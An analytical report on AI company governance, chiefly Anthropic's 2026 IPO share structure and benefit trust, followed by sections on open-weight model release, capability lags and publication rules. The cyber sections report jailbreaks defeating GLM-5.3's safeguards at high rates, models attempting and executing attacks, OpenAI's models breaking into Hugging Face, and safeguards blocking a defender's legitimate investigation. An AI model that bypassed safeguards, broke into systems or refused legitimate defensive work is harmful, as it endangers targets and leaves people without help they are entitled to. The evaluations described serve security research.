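Delaware's statute doesn't specify how much weight the directors of a public benefit corporation must give to each of the interests they balance, so a board that nearly always favoured profit could still claim to have struck a balance. The statute also lets a company shield its directors from paying damages for balancing those interests badly. Every two years the board must tell shareholders how it has promoted the public benefit, but it need not tell anyone else, or measure itself against an outside standard, unless the company's certificate of incorporation requires it.

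A shareholder needs a $2 million stake to sue, which was about 20,600 shares at Anthropic's closing price on its first day of trading. Many investors could afford that, but such suits have been very rare, and no Delaware court appears to have held a board liable for giving a public benefit too little weight. A shareholder who won would have paid lawyers to make the company spend money on other people, and the shares might fall as a result. Members of the public have the best reason to sue, but they have no right to. Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic who described public benefit corporation status as giving the board "a flexibility, not a mandate", told TIME that he knew of no way for the public to enforce the company's purpose in court.

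The flexibility matters most when somebody tries to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. The offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that refusing it would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered the public's interests.

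But shareholders may want to sell even if they care about the purpose. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales predicted that market pressure would slowly destroy companies' social missions, a process they called "amoral drift". *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* applies this idea to OpenAI. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 if it keeps its purpose and $120 if the purpose is dropped, and a buyer who intends to drop it offers $110. The shareholders might all prefer that the company refuse, but each owns too few shares to affect the outcome, so each may as well take the extra $10 a share.

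PBC status alone is a weak defence against this. Shareholders can replace directors who resist, and since 2020 a simple majority of votes has generally been enough to give up the status. The PBCs on the stock market don't offer much of a test. ABC News lists the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems. All are far smaller than Anthropic, and none is in a business where the public purpose might require stopping work on the main product.

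### Who votes on what at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares. The table combines the description in Anthropic's November 2026 registration statement with details from Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | Most matters, with one vote per share but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
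| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | The same matters, with 50.1% of the total | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

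The Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Before the offering, the trust could fill four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. If the board stays that size, the co-founders will in practice choose the other three directors through their Class F share. Public shareholders can vote on those three, but the co-founders can outvote them even if they are unanimous. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes.

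The Class F share is new. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, and that the aim was to protect them from outside shareholders. Each co-founder owned about 240 million Class A shares, roughly 1.4% of the company, so the seven together owned about a tenth. A majority of the seven decides how to cast the Class F votes. Four co-founders with less than 6% of the shares could therefore win any ordinary vote, and they would keep that power even if they gave away nearly all their shares. If the seven cannot agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's votes.

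The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. If exactly three remained, two could control it. Once the share disappears, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article. Staggered terms slow a hostile takeover because a buyer cannot replace the whole board at once. The trust's share has no end date.

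This is a much better defence against amoral drift than PBC status. A buyer who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the general votes and no say over the trust's directors. Amazon and Google's Class N shares also carry no ordinary vote, though the two companies could still put pressure on Anthropic in other ways, as Microsoft did on OpenAI through its contracts.

### What the trust can do

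The trust's power lies mostly in choosing directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the registration statement, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. The trustees choose directors and give advice, the directors supervise the executives, and the executives decide what to build and sell. Before the offering, Anthropic also had to give the trust advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, suggests that this notice would give the trust time to act through its directors.

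The trust has been slow to use even this power. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust made up a majority of the board. Jay Kreps, one of them, resigned in May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. The trust had still not filled the seat on 7 October, less than three weeks before Anthropic published its registration statement. During those months Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could generally break a tie. The trust could have restored its majority by appointing someone, but it left the deciding seat empty while the company redesigned its governance, which was weak supervision.

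The trustees' backgrounds matter too. As of late October they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was an early trustee but left in 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston, a business ethics professor, wrote that the trust seemed well equipped to think about foreign policy and economic disruption, but less so about losing control of an AI. Mowshowitz similarly calls it a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

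Trustees who are not specialists can take advice from people who are. Experience of running large institutions is useful for choosing directors, but less useful for judging whether the company's own experts are too optimistic about a dangerous model. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

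Anthropic also uses looser listing rules. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require the committee that nominates directors to be independent. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee.

### Who can overrule the trust

Investors would be wary of a trust that nobody could overrule, and Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think it would also be bad for the mission. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes their main example, the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that the company selling the ice cream in Israel would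 lose its licence.

Several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever, worth almost $1 billion in total. Unilever's shares fell by more than a fifth in six months, though it would be hard to prove that the dispute caused all of it. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights, which they had tried to prevent. It later spun off its ice cream business. Fried thinks the directors who dismissed Sam Altman hurt their own cause in much the same way.

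In June 2026 Fried considered Anthropic's model better because a supermajority of its investors could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Trustees who knew this would push the company the way they wanted but stop before they provoked a revolt. The same threat would also stop them from protecting the purpose when doing so would cost shareholders so much that they might end the trust.

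The terms have since changed, or at least become clearer. In early October loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate that let shareholders override the trust, and assumed that any such rule was in the unpublished trust agreement. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. If that is right, the check on the trust comes from people inside the company, including the executives whom the trust's directors are supposed to supervise. Fried's argument relied instead on pressure from investors, who might object to too much caution.

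Employees who joined Anthropic for its mission might refuse to help the founders remove the trust. They might also side with a popular chief executive, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff did in 2023, and many would have their own shares to consider. Needing their consent makes it harder for the founders to remove the trust for bad reasons, but it is a weak safeguard if founders and staff agree that the trust has become an obstacle.

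Anthropic would still be a PBC if it lost the trust. KSL reports that directors would have to follow its public-purpose provisions even if the Class T share ended up with someone who did not care about the mission. That would leave the directors with a duty that courts have hardly ever enforced.

### What investors paid for the shares

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its own estimate. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and closed the day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). CBS News put the amount raised at $81.3 billion (2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

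Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that PBC status might lead some investors to discount the stock. If there was a discount, it did not prevent a record offering, though nobody can observe what the same company's shares would have sold for without the trust. Investors are also used to buying shares with weak voting rights. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

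Anthropic's high share price may mean that investors understood the company might one day give up a great deal of profit for its purpose and bought the shares anyway, or that they didn't expect it to. Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement supports the second explanation. He thinks it plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, although it does mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI warned its investors more bluntly in 2019. A prominent warning would give shareholders less reason to feel misled if Anthropic later halted an important model.

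Anthropic has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. It put 846.8 million Class N shares into the fund, worth about $82 billion at the first day's closing price. That is a very large gift, but it gives the public no vote. Class N shares turn into voting Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, and the co-founders would still have 50.1%. The fund lets Anthropic share its profits with the public without giving the public any say over how it earns them. How much good it does will depend partly on the share price, so a decision to slow down for safety would leave the fund with less to spend. (The co-founders have made separate pledges to give away most of their own wealth.)

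### DeepMind asked too late, and xAI gave its status up

DeepMind's leaders spent years after the 2014 sale to Google trying to loosen its control. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that, in talks with Google, they had sought a separate legal structure of a kind that nonprofits use, arguing that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks without agreeing. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain.

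DeepMind had little to bargain with by then, because Google owned it and paid for its computing power. Anthropic's founders could choose a structure at the start. Fried contrasts this with OpenAI, which had to adapt a charity each time it needed more money. Timing is not the only factor, since Anthropic's founders obtained their new votes in 2026, after investors had put in tens of billions of dollars. They were negotiating from a strong position, with buyers competing for the shares.

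Google DeepMind still says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, but its parent is an ordinary company with no special legal duty to pursue that mission. Google's motto "Don't Be Evil", which appeared in the prospectus for its 2004 public offering, was not legally binding either.

xAI, Musk's AI company, had the legal status and dropped it. It began in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's equivalent of a PBC, and its registered purpose was to advance scientific discovery and deepen understanding of the universe. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had ended this status by May 2024, a few months before Musk sued OpenAI in federal court for abandoning its charitable mission.

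xAI's decision to stop being a benefit corporation attracted so little attention that the Future of Life Institute (2025) still listed it as one in July 2025. The institute also noted that Nevada lets its attorney general sue a benefit corporation that departs from its mission, while Delaware does not. That power, if it exists, is of little use against a company that can give up the status. Musk controlled xAI, and the company had no trust that could object to the change.

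### Comparing the structures with the conduct

In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, published a comparison of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic by the law professor Maroussia Lévesque. Lévesque notes that the three make very similar promises to benefit humanity but have different legal structures, and that OpenAI has changed its own twice. If structure matters, companies with stronger formal commitments should behave differently from an ordinary corporation like Google's parent. Lévesque describes each structure, compares it with what the company has done, and considers how others might enforce the missions.

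The report concludes that the companies "all ultimately move to the beat of the market", and choose money when it conflicts with their mission. The main cause is the cost of AI, which forces the companies to keep raising money from investors. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Lévesque claims in the announcement of the report, *Coming Soon* (2026), that structures meant to balance profit with broader responsibilities cannot withstand financial pressure, and that upcoming public offerings add to that pressure.

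The comparison gives good reason to doubt that a legal form alone can hold a company to a public purpose, but it is weaker evidence that the forms make no difference. Three companies are a small sample, and nobody assigned their structures at random. They also compete for the same customers and researchers, so even a company with a strong structure might copy its rivals. A structure could also matter most in decisions that outsiders seldom see. For example, few people would know that OpenAI's safety committee had delayed models if its chair had not had to testify in Musk's lawsuit.

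The report also came out on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, so it could not include evidence of how the new share classes work under pressure from the stock market, such as shareholders complaining about a costly decision.

Fan and Nguyen, who studied the governance of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, want corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. Founders could not drop a legally required committee the way xAI dropped its benefit corporation status, which was voluntary. But the requirement would not ensure that the committee's members knew enough, or were independent enough, to overrule a chief executive.

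### When a company paid for its purpose

The best counterexample to Lévesque's conclusion is Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, less than 1% of its revenue for the first nine months of the year, but the label could have cost it much more.

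Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* argues that the structures of Anthropic and OpenAI may help explain why they responded differently. On this view, Anthropic's operating company exists mainly to pursue a social mission, while OpenAI has increasingly separated its business from its mission, with a company that earns money and a foundation that gives some of it away. People running a company like Anthropic should therefore find it more natural to turn down a contract that conflicts with the mission.

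This is possible, but the founders' views explain the refusal at least as well. Dario Amodei publicly defended it as his own position, and no public evidence shows that the trust or its directors had to push him. The refusal may even have helped Anthropic's business in other ways, by appealing to employees and customers who shared its concerns.

An earlier decision is also evidence of the founders' influence. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, because he worried about setting off a race. Anthropic probably lost an early lead with the public as a result. It was already a PBC, but the trust did not yet exist and so cannot have been responsible for the delay.

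PBC status may still have helped in both cases by making it harder for shareholders to object. That protection is useful when founders want to bear a cost, and it is roughly what Israel meant by flexibility. But it also protects founders who change their minds, and Anthropic has already made some of its caution conditional on what its rivals do.

There would be better evidence that the structure works if the trust's directors had blocked something profitable that the founders wanted, but no such case is publicly known. Ben & Jerry's independent directors did defy their owner, but Unilever reversed their decision within about a year. Fried argues that people designing a company's governance should think in decades and imagine less congenial successors. Anthropic's structure may not face that test until so many co-founders have left that their special share disappears. The trust would then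 have the strongest hold on the board, and the trustees might be people none of the founders had met.

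## Does free release spread power or danger?

Hibbard and Goertzel wanted open designs because they feared that a small elite would otherwise control AGI. Their critics fear that open designs will help terrorists and careless competitors. Both could be right about the same release. Bostrom weighed the two concerns in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) and concluded that openness was probably good in the short term but could be dangerous in the last stages of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Researchers have since measured how easily people could misuse open models and how quickly these models follow closed ones, so some of his reasoning can now be checked.

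### Faster spread and lower profits

Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean publishing code and scientific ideas as soon as practicable. In the short term, this lets more people use existing techniques at almost no cost. But, as Arrow pointed out, a company earns less from an idea its rivals can copy, so it may invest less in the next one.

Bostrom thought some incentives to innovate would remain even if ideas were free. Copying takes time, so an inventor keeps a head start, and a company can sell something that goes with the free idea, such as technical support. Companies also need to do some research of their own to keep up with everyone else's.

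The effect of openness on progress depends on whether it is required or voluntary. If a law made every developer publish, they would all expect lower profits, and Bostrom could not say whether research would speed up or slow down. A single laboratory that chooses to publish more is more likely to speed up research, because it does not reduce its competitors' rewards in the same way. This is especially so if it works on theory rather than a competing product.

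Faster progress would help people alive today, since almost 1% of the population dies each year, but it would leave less time to make powerful AI safe. Bostrom expected small increases in openness to have only a modest effect on speed. He worried more that openness would make the race between developers closer.

### Why a lead matters for safety

Bostrom gives the example of a safety measure that takes six months to design and test, and that developers can start on only once the rest of the AI works. The leading developer might stop to do this while its nearest rival does not.

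- **A leader twelve months ahead** finishes the safety work and is still six months ahead.
- **A leader two months ahead** loses first place after two months. When it finishes, it is four months behind a rival that skipped the work.

Openness shortens leads because developers with the same code and methods differ mainly in their data and computing power. It also puts more developers near the front, and one reckless developer is enough to make the others' caution useless. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two developers (1 − 0.9²) and 88% with twenty.

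A long lead also lets a developer choose a safer system that performs worse. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a close competitor would find it very hard to choose the safe one.

Open weights probably do less to tighten the race than the openness Bostrom described, because they give people a finished model without the full method for building a better one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. The effect also depends on who releases the weights. A leader that publishes its best model gives up most of its lead. If a company four months behind publishes its best model instead, the leader keeps its four-month lead, but everyone further back can now use that company's model.

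### Would many owners be safer than one?

Bostrom agreed with advocates of openness that it makes a monopoly on AGI less likely. But if everyone has the same algorithms, the people with the most computing power have the strongest AI, so control of AGI would roughly follow existing wealth and political power. Some people might prefer that to control by whichever company happened to make a breakthrough.

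However, if computing power is plentiful and only one idea is missing, openness could help a tiny group win. A closed race gives large groups a disproportionate advantage because each group has to make every discovery itself, whereas a small group in an open race needs only the last idea. In a hypothetical race between one laboratory of 100 researchers and 100 researchers who each work alone, the laboratory wins half the time if a group's chance of winning is proportional to its size, and 99% of the time if the chance is proportional to the square of its size.

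Bostrom thought the overall political effect of openness would probably be to increase existential risk. Some future technology might make attack much easier than defence, and controls would be harder to agree on in a world with many independent owners of AGI. He also doubted that many AIs would keep each other in check, as Goertzel and Pitt hoped, because AIs built from the same open design could share the same flaw. Bostrom's judgement depends on coordinated control being reasonably benign. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is the more likely disaster could accept most of his analysis and still favour openness.

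Bostrom did not treat all openness alike.

| What a developer shares | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and code | Ideas spread faster and a monopoly is less likely | A closer race | Better early than late |
| Safety methods | Outsiders can use and improve them | They may reveal other secrets | Good |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may hurry | Mixed |
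| Goals and governance | Rivals have more reason to trust the project | None that he stresses | Generally good |

### How far behind open models are

Several groups have estimated how long open models take to match closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index of test scores, and the research group Epoch AI used a similar index of its own. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a model from another Chinese company. Two other estimates cover only hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry wrote *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* for Epoch AI.

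| Estimate | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best from the US | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | The best available on each day | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
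| AISI, July 2026, hacking only | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026, hacking only | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the variation in estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones comes from the choice of test. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, its model matched closed models that were about two months old. CAISI included some tests whose questions are not public and found a lag of eight months. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and Epoch AI thinks the makers of open models do this more aggressively than the makers of closed ones. Closed laboratories also hold back some of their best models. The shortest estimates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

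The general gap shows no clear sign of closing. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026, and Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind that December. Epoch AI's average was three months for 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026. But in hacking, AISI found a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

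Popular rankings can exaggerate a new model's strength. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked above Anthropic's recent flagship, Opus 4.8, in one comparison of written answers. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, the American models took full control of a target in about 20 of 41 attempts, and Kimi K3 never did.

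Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests that the gap is less in knowledge than in the ability to complete a long operation without losing track. The gap in that ability may still be shrinking, because at the end of 2025 no publicly evaluated model could solve anything on one of Irregular's hardest tests, and Kimi K3 now can.

The leader usually could not pause safely for as long as these lags, because other closed developers are closer behind than open ones. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158 points on Epoch AI's scale, the best models from Anthropic and Google scored about 156 or 157, and the best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 152. If OpenAI had paused, Anthropic or Google would probably have overtaken it before any open model did. Closed development has therefore not produced the long, safe lead that Bostrom's argument depends on, and banning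 open weights would not create one.

### Who can use an open model

Running the best free models takes a lot of computing power. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, about the combined memory of ten Nvidia H200 data-centre chips. A university could buy that many, but few individuals could.

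Paying someone else to run the model is much cheaper. In AISI's simulated network attack, a long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Smaller models can run at home on a consumer graphics card, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that such models matched frontier models released no more than a year earlier.

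Some people can also adapt open models to needs that large companies neglect. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who use their phones offline to diagnose diseased cassava. Users can keep their data private, and no company can change or withdraw their copy of a model.

Open models also limit what closed companies can charge. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Customers who dislike a closed company's prices or rules can now switch to an open model.

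Owners of data centres would still have a large advantage over other users. If a model needs ten chips, a university with 100 chips can run ten copies, and a company with a million can run 100,000. If the model were an AGI that did research, the company would get 10,000 times as much research from the same weights. The company could also afford to train the next model. Bostrom's prediction that openness would make hardware more important looks right. This is a serious problem for the claim that free release spreads power, because free release lets many people use AI but gives most people little control over how it develops.

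### Who benefits from a hacking model

Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw the model, and people can remove its safeguards. AISI says that releasing a model that is very good at hacking creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Evaluators have found the safeguards on recent open models weak even before anyone removes them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They wrote for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, the maker of GLM. But Epoch AI also found reason for concern when GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes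 that were public but had not yet reached users.

These experiments measure what a model can do for an attacker, not how much damage attackers do. The simulated network, for example, had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests also provide little evidence about other dangers, such as biological weapons.

Defenders can use openly released models too. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, safeguards stopped American models from helping with the investigation. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated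 because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

Papadatos's argument is more convincing for organisations that update their software slowly, and Epoch AI's Firefox result supports it, while Delangue's is more convincing for technically skilled organisations like Hugging Face. Openly releasing a hacking model therefore tends to widen the security gap between well-defended and badly defended organisations, at least until the slow ones can automate their repairs.

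Governments have not settled on a response. In August 2026 the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open models, but by September, according to Mozilla, it had debated a ban and decided against it. The White House's voluntary review of powerful models reportedly excludes open ones. An American ban would have a limited effect on what attackers could download, because the strongest open models come from China.

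### Distillation and leaks

A developer can lose control of a model without releasing it publicly. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later. Rivals can also imitate a closed model by training their own model on its answers, a method called distillation.

Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the poor hacking results of Kimi K3, Moonshot's model, support the accusation. Those results are weak evidence by themselves, because a model developed without copying could also be bad at hacking.

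If distillation is the main reason open models keep up, a closed company loses part of its lead whenever it sells access to its best model. It could protect that lead by checking its customers more carefully or by restricting the model to its own staff. Restricting the model to staff would concentrate power even more than ordinary closed development does, because the public could not use the model at all. If distillation is only one factor, stopping it would widen the gap less, and so would do less for people who want a long lead for safety.

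### Releasing less, or later

**Delayed release.** Z.ai let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, a delay of two weeks according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, thought this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control of the model once the weights were published.

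A delay helps only if defenders can repair their systems before it ends, and two weeks is very little time for that. A six-month delay would help more, but the model would be out of date by the time the public got it. The developer would also lose some of the attention and customers that a release attracts.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Between four and five months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which Anthropic considers similarly strong at building attacks. An immediate public release of Mythos Preview would have denied defenders this valuable head start.

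This approach makes outsiders depend on the company to decide who is trustworthy, and Hugging Face's experience shows that a legitimate defender can be left without help. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires the weights, so researchers who can only send questions to a model cannot do it. A company could give them the weights under supervision, but each additional copy makes a leak more likely.

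Bostrom pointed out that a project could publish freely while AGI was distant and stop when the race became dangerous. Most of what it published early would have spread anyway by the final stage. But rivals would have less reason to hurry if they believed the project would share AGI, and it cannot assure them of that while it keeps the option of closing.

Bostrom considered sharing only safety methods clearly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else. It lets cautious developers help careless ones without handing over a powerful model. But outsiders cannot confirm that a method works on a model they cannot examine, and sharing methods does not spread profits or control. Developers may also find it hard to tell which discoveries are safe to share, the problem that led MIRI to keep its research private.

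## What researchers may publish, and who gets the credit

Scientists build their reputations by publishing discoveries first. A company that relies on trade secrets has reason to prevent publication, because publishing a secret permanently ends its legal protection. Secrecy also makes it harder for other employers to see how good a researcher is. Some companies let their scientists publish anyway, because it attracts recruits and because staff who keep up with outside science may do better work.

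### What scientists pay for the right to publish

To find out how much scientists value this right, *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compared the job offers each biologist had received. *Scientific workforce* (Williams, 2015) explains the design. Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral job at a leading university or medical centre. The main sample was 66 people with 164 offers in total. For each offer, he recorded the salary and how far the employer would let the researcher publish and continue existing projects.

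Stern found almost no link between pay and scientific freedom when he compared different biologists, probably because the ablest people got offers that were better in both respects. When he compared job offers made to the same person, employers that favoured open science paid about 20% less. He got a similar result when he left out universities, so low academic pay does not explain the difference.

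The sample is small, and AI researchers may differ from biologists. Stern also could not tell whether scientists wanted to share knowledge or just wanted a list of papers to show their next employer. *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, suggests that this motive affects how much extra pay they need to give up publishing. Those who valued papers mainly for their careers needed less than those who wanted to advance knowledge. Some scientists needed no extra pay, while abler and better-trained ones needed more. A company that requires secrecy may therefore have to pay the most extra to the scientists it most wants to hire.

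### When academic freedom is worth its cost

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, used Stern's finding to explain why universities suit some research and companies suit the rest. They put the pay gap at 20% to 30% and thought it understated the value of freedom, because some scientists would refuse a company job at any wage. The study of DuPont's mice used a version of their model, in which a company does better than a university at a given stage only when pV is greater than z. As before, p is the chance that the practical approach succeeds, V is the value of success at that stage, and z is the extra pay a scientist needs to accept the less appealing approach. Two more quantities show where the rule comes from:

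- **R** is what a scientist could earn in another profession.
- **α** is the chance that the scientist will prefer the practical approach, the only one that can complete the stage.

A university lets its scientists choose their approach, so it pays only R and expects to gain αpV − R. A company always orders the practical approach, which overrules the scientist's preference with probability 1 − α. It must therefore pay R + (1 − α)z, and it expects to gain pV − R − (1 − α)z.

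Academic freedom therefore saves (1 − α)z in wages and loses (1 − α)pV in expected value, so it is worth having when z is greater than pV.

Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug worth $10 billion that takes ten stages to develop. A company scientist costs $200,000 a year and an academic $100,000. The chance that the last nine stages all succeed may be only one in a thousand, so completing the first is worth about $10 million. To finish the calculation, suppose that scientists prefer the practical approach 80% of the time, and that a year of one scientist's practical work adds 3 percentage points to the chance of success.

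| | First stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Value of success | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Expected value lost through freedom (0.2 × 0.03 × value) | $60,000 | $60 million |
| Wages saved through freedom | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Better arrangement | Let scientists choose | Direct them |

Companies can also take over too early. In an eight-stage example from the paper, the best plan is to leave the first three stages to universities, which gives the project a 7.8% chance of success. If a company takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4%, because the company pays higher wages and so hires only about two scientists for the second stage. The example favors universities because it assumes that academics cost nothing.

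If AGI is close to the market, the next success could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the wage saving would hardly matter. Under the model, companies then do better if they tell researchers what to work on. Google seems to be moving this way. According to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, the Financial Times found in July 2026 that most of the people who wrote the AlphaFold papers had moved to other work within a year. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had won DeepMind's leaders a Nobel Prize.

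The conclusion changes if AGI still needs a fundamentally new idea. Aghion and colleagues show that a company may ignore the more basic of two projects, even if it is more valuable, because paying company wages for that long would make it unprofitable. Academics who are free to choose their work would make some progress on both. The model also assumes that people do the research. AI agents need no extra pay to follow orders, so academic freedom will save less in wages as they take over more of the work.

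In the model, freedom to choose a project and freedom to publish go together, but an AI company can let researchers explore whatever they like and still withhold the results from publication.

### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. The embargo could apply to "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to a post on joshuaberkowitz.us.

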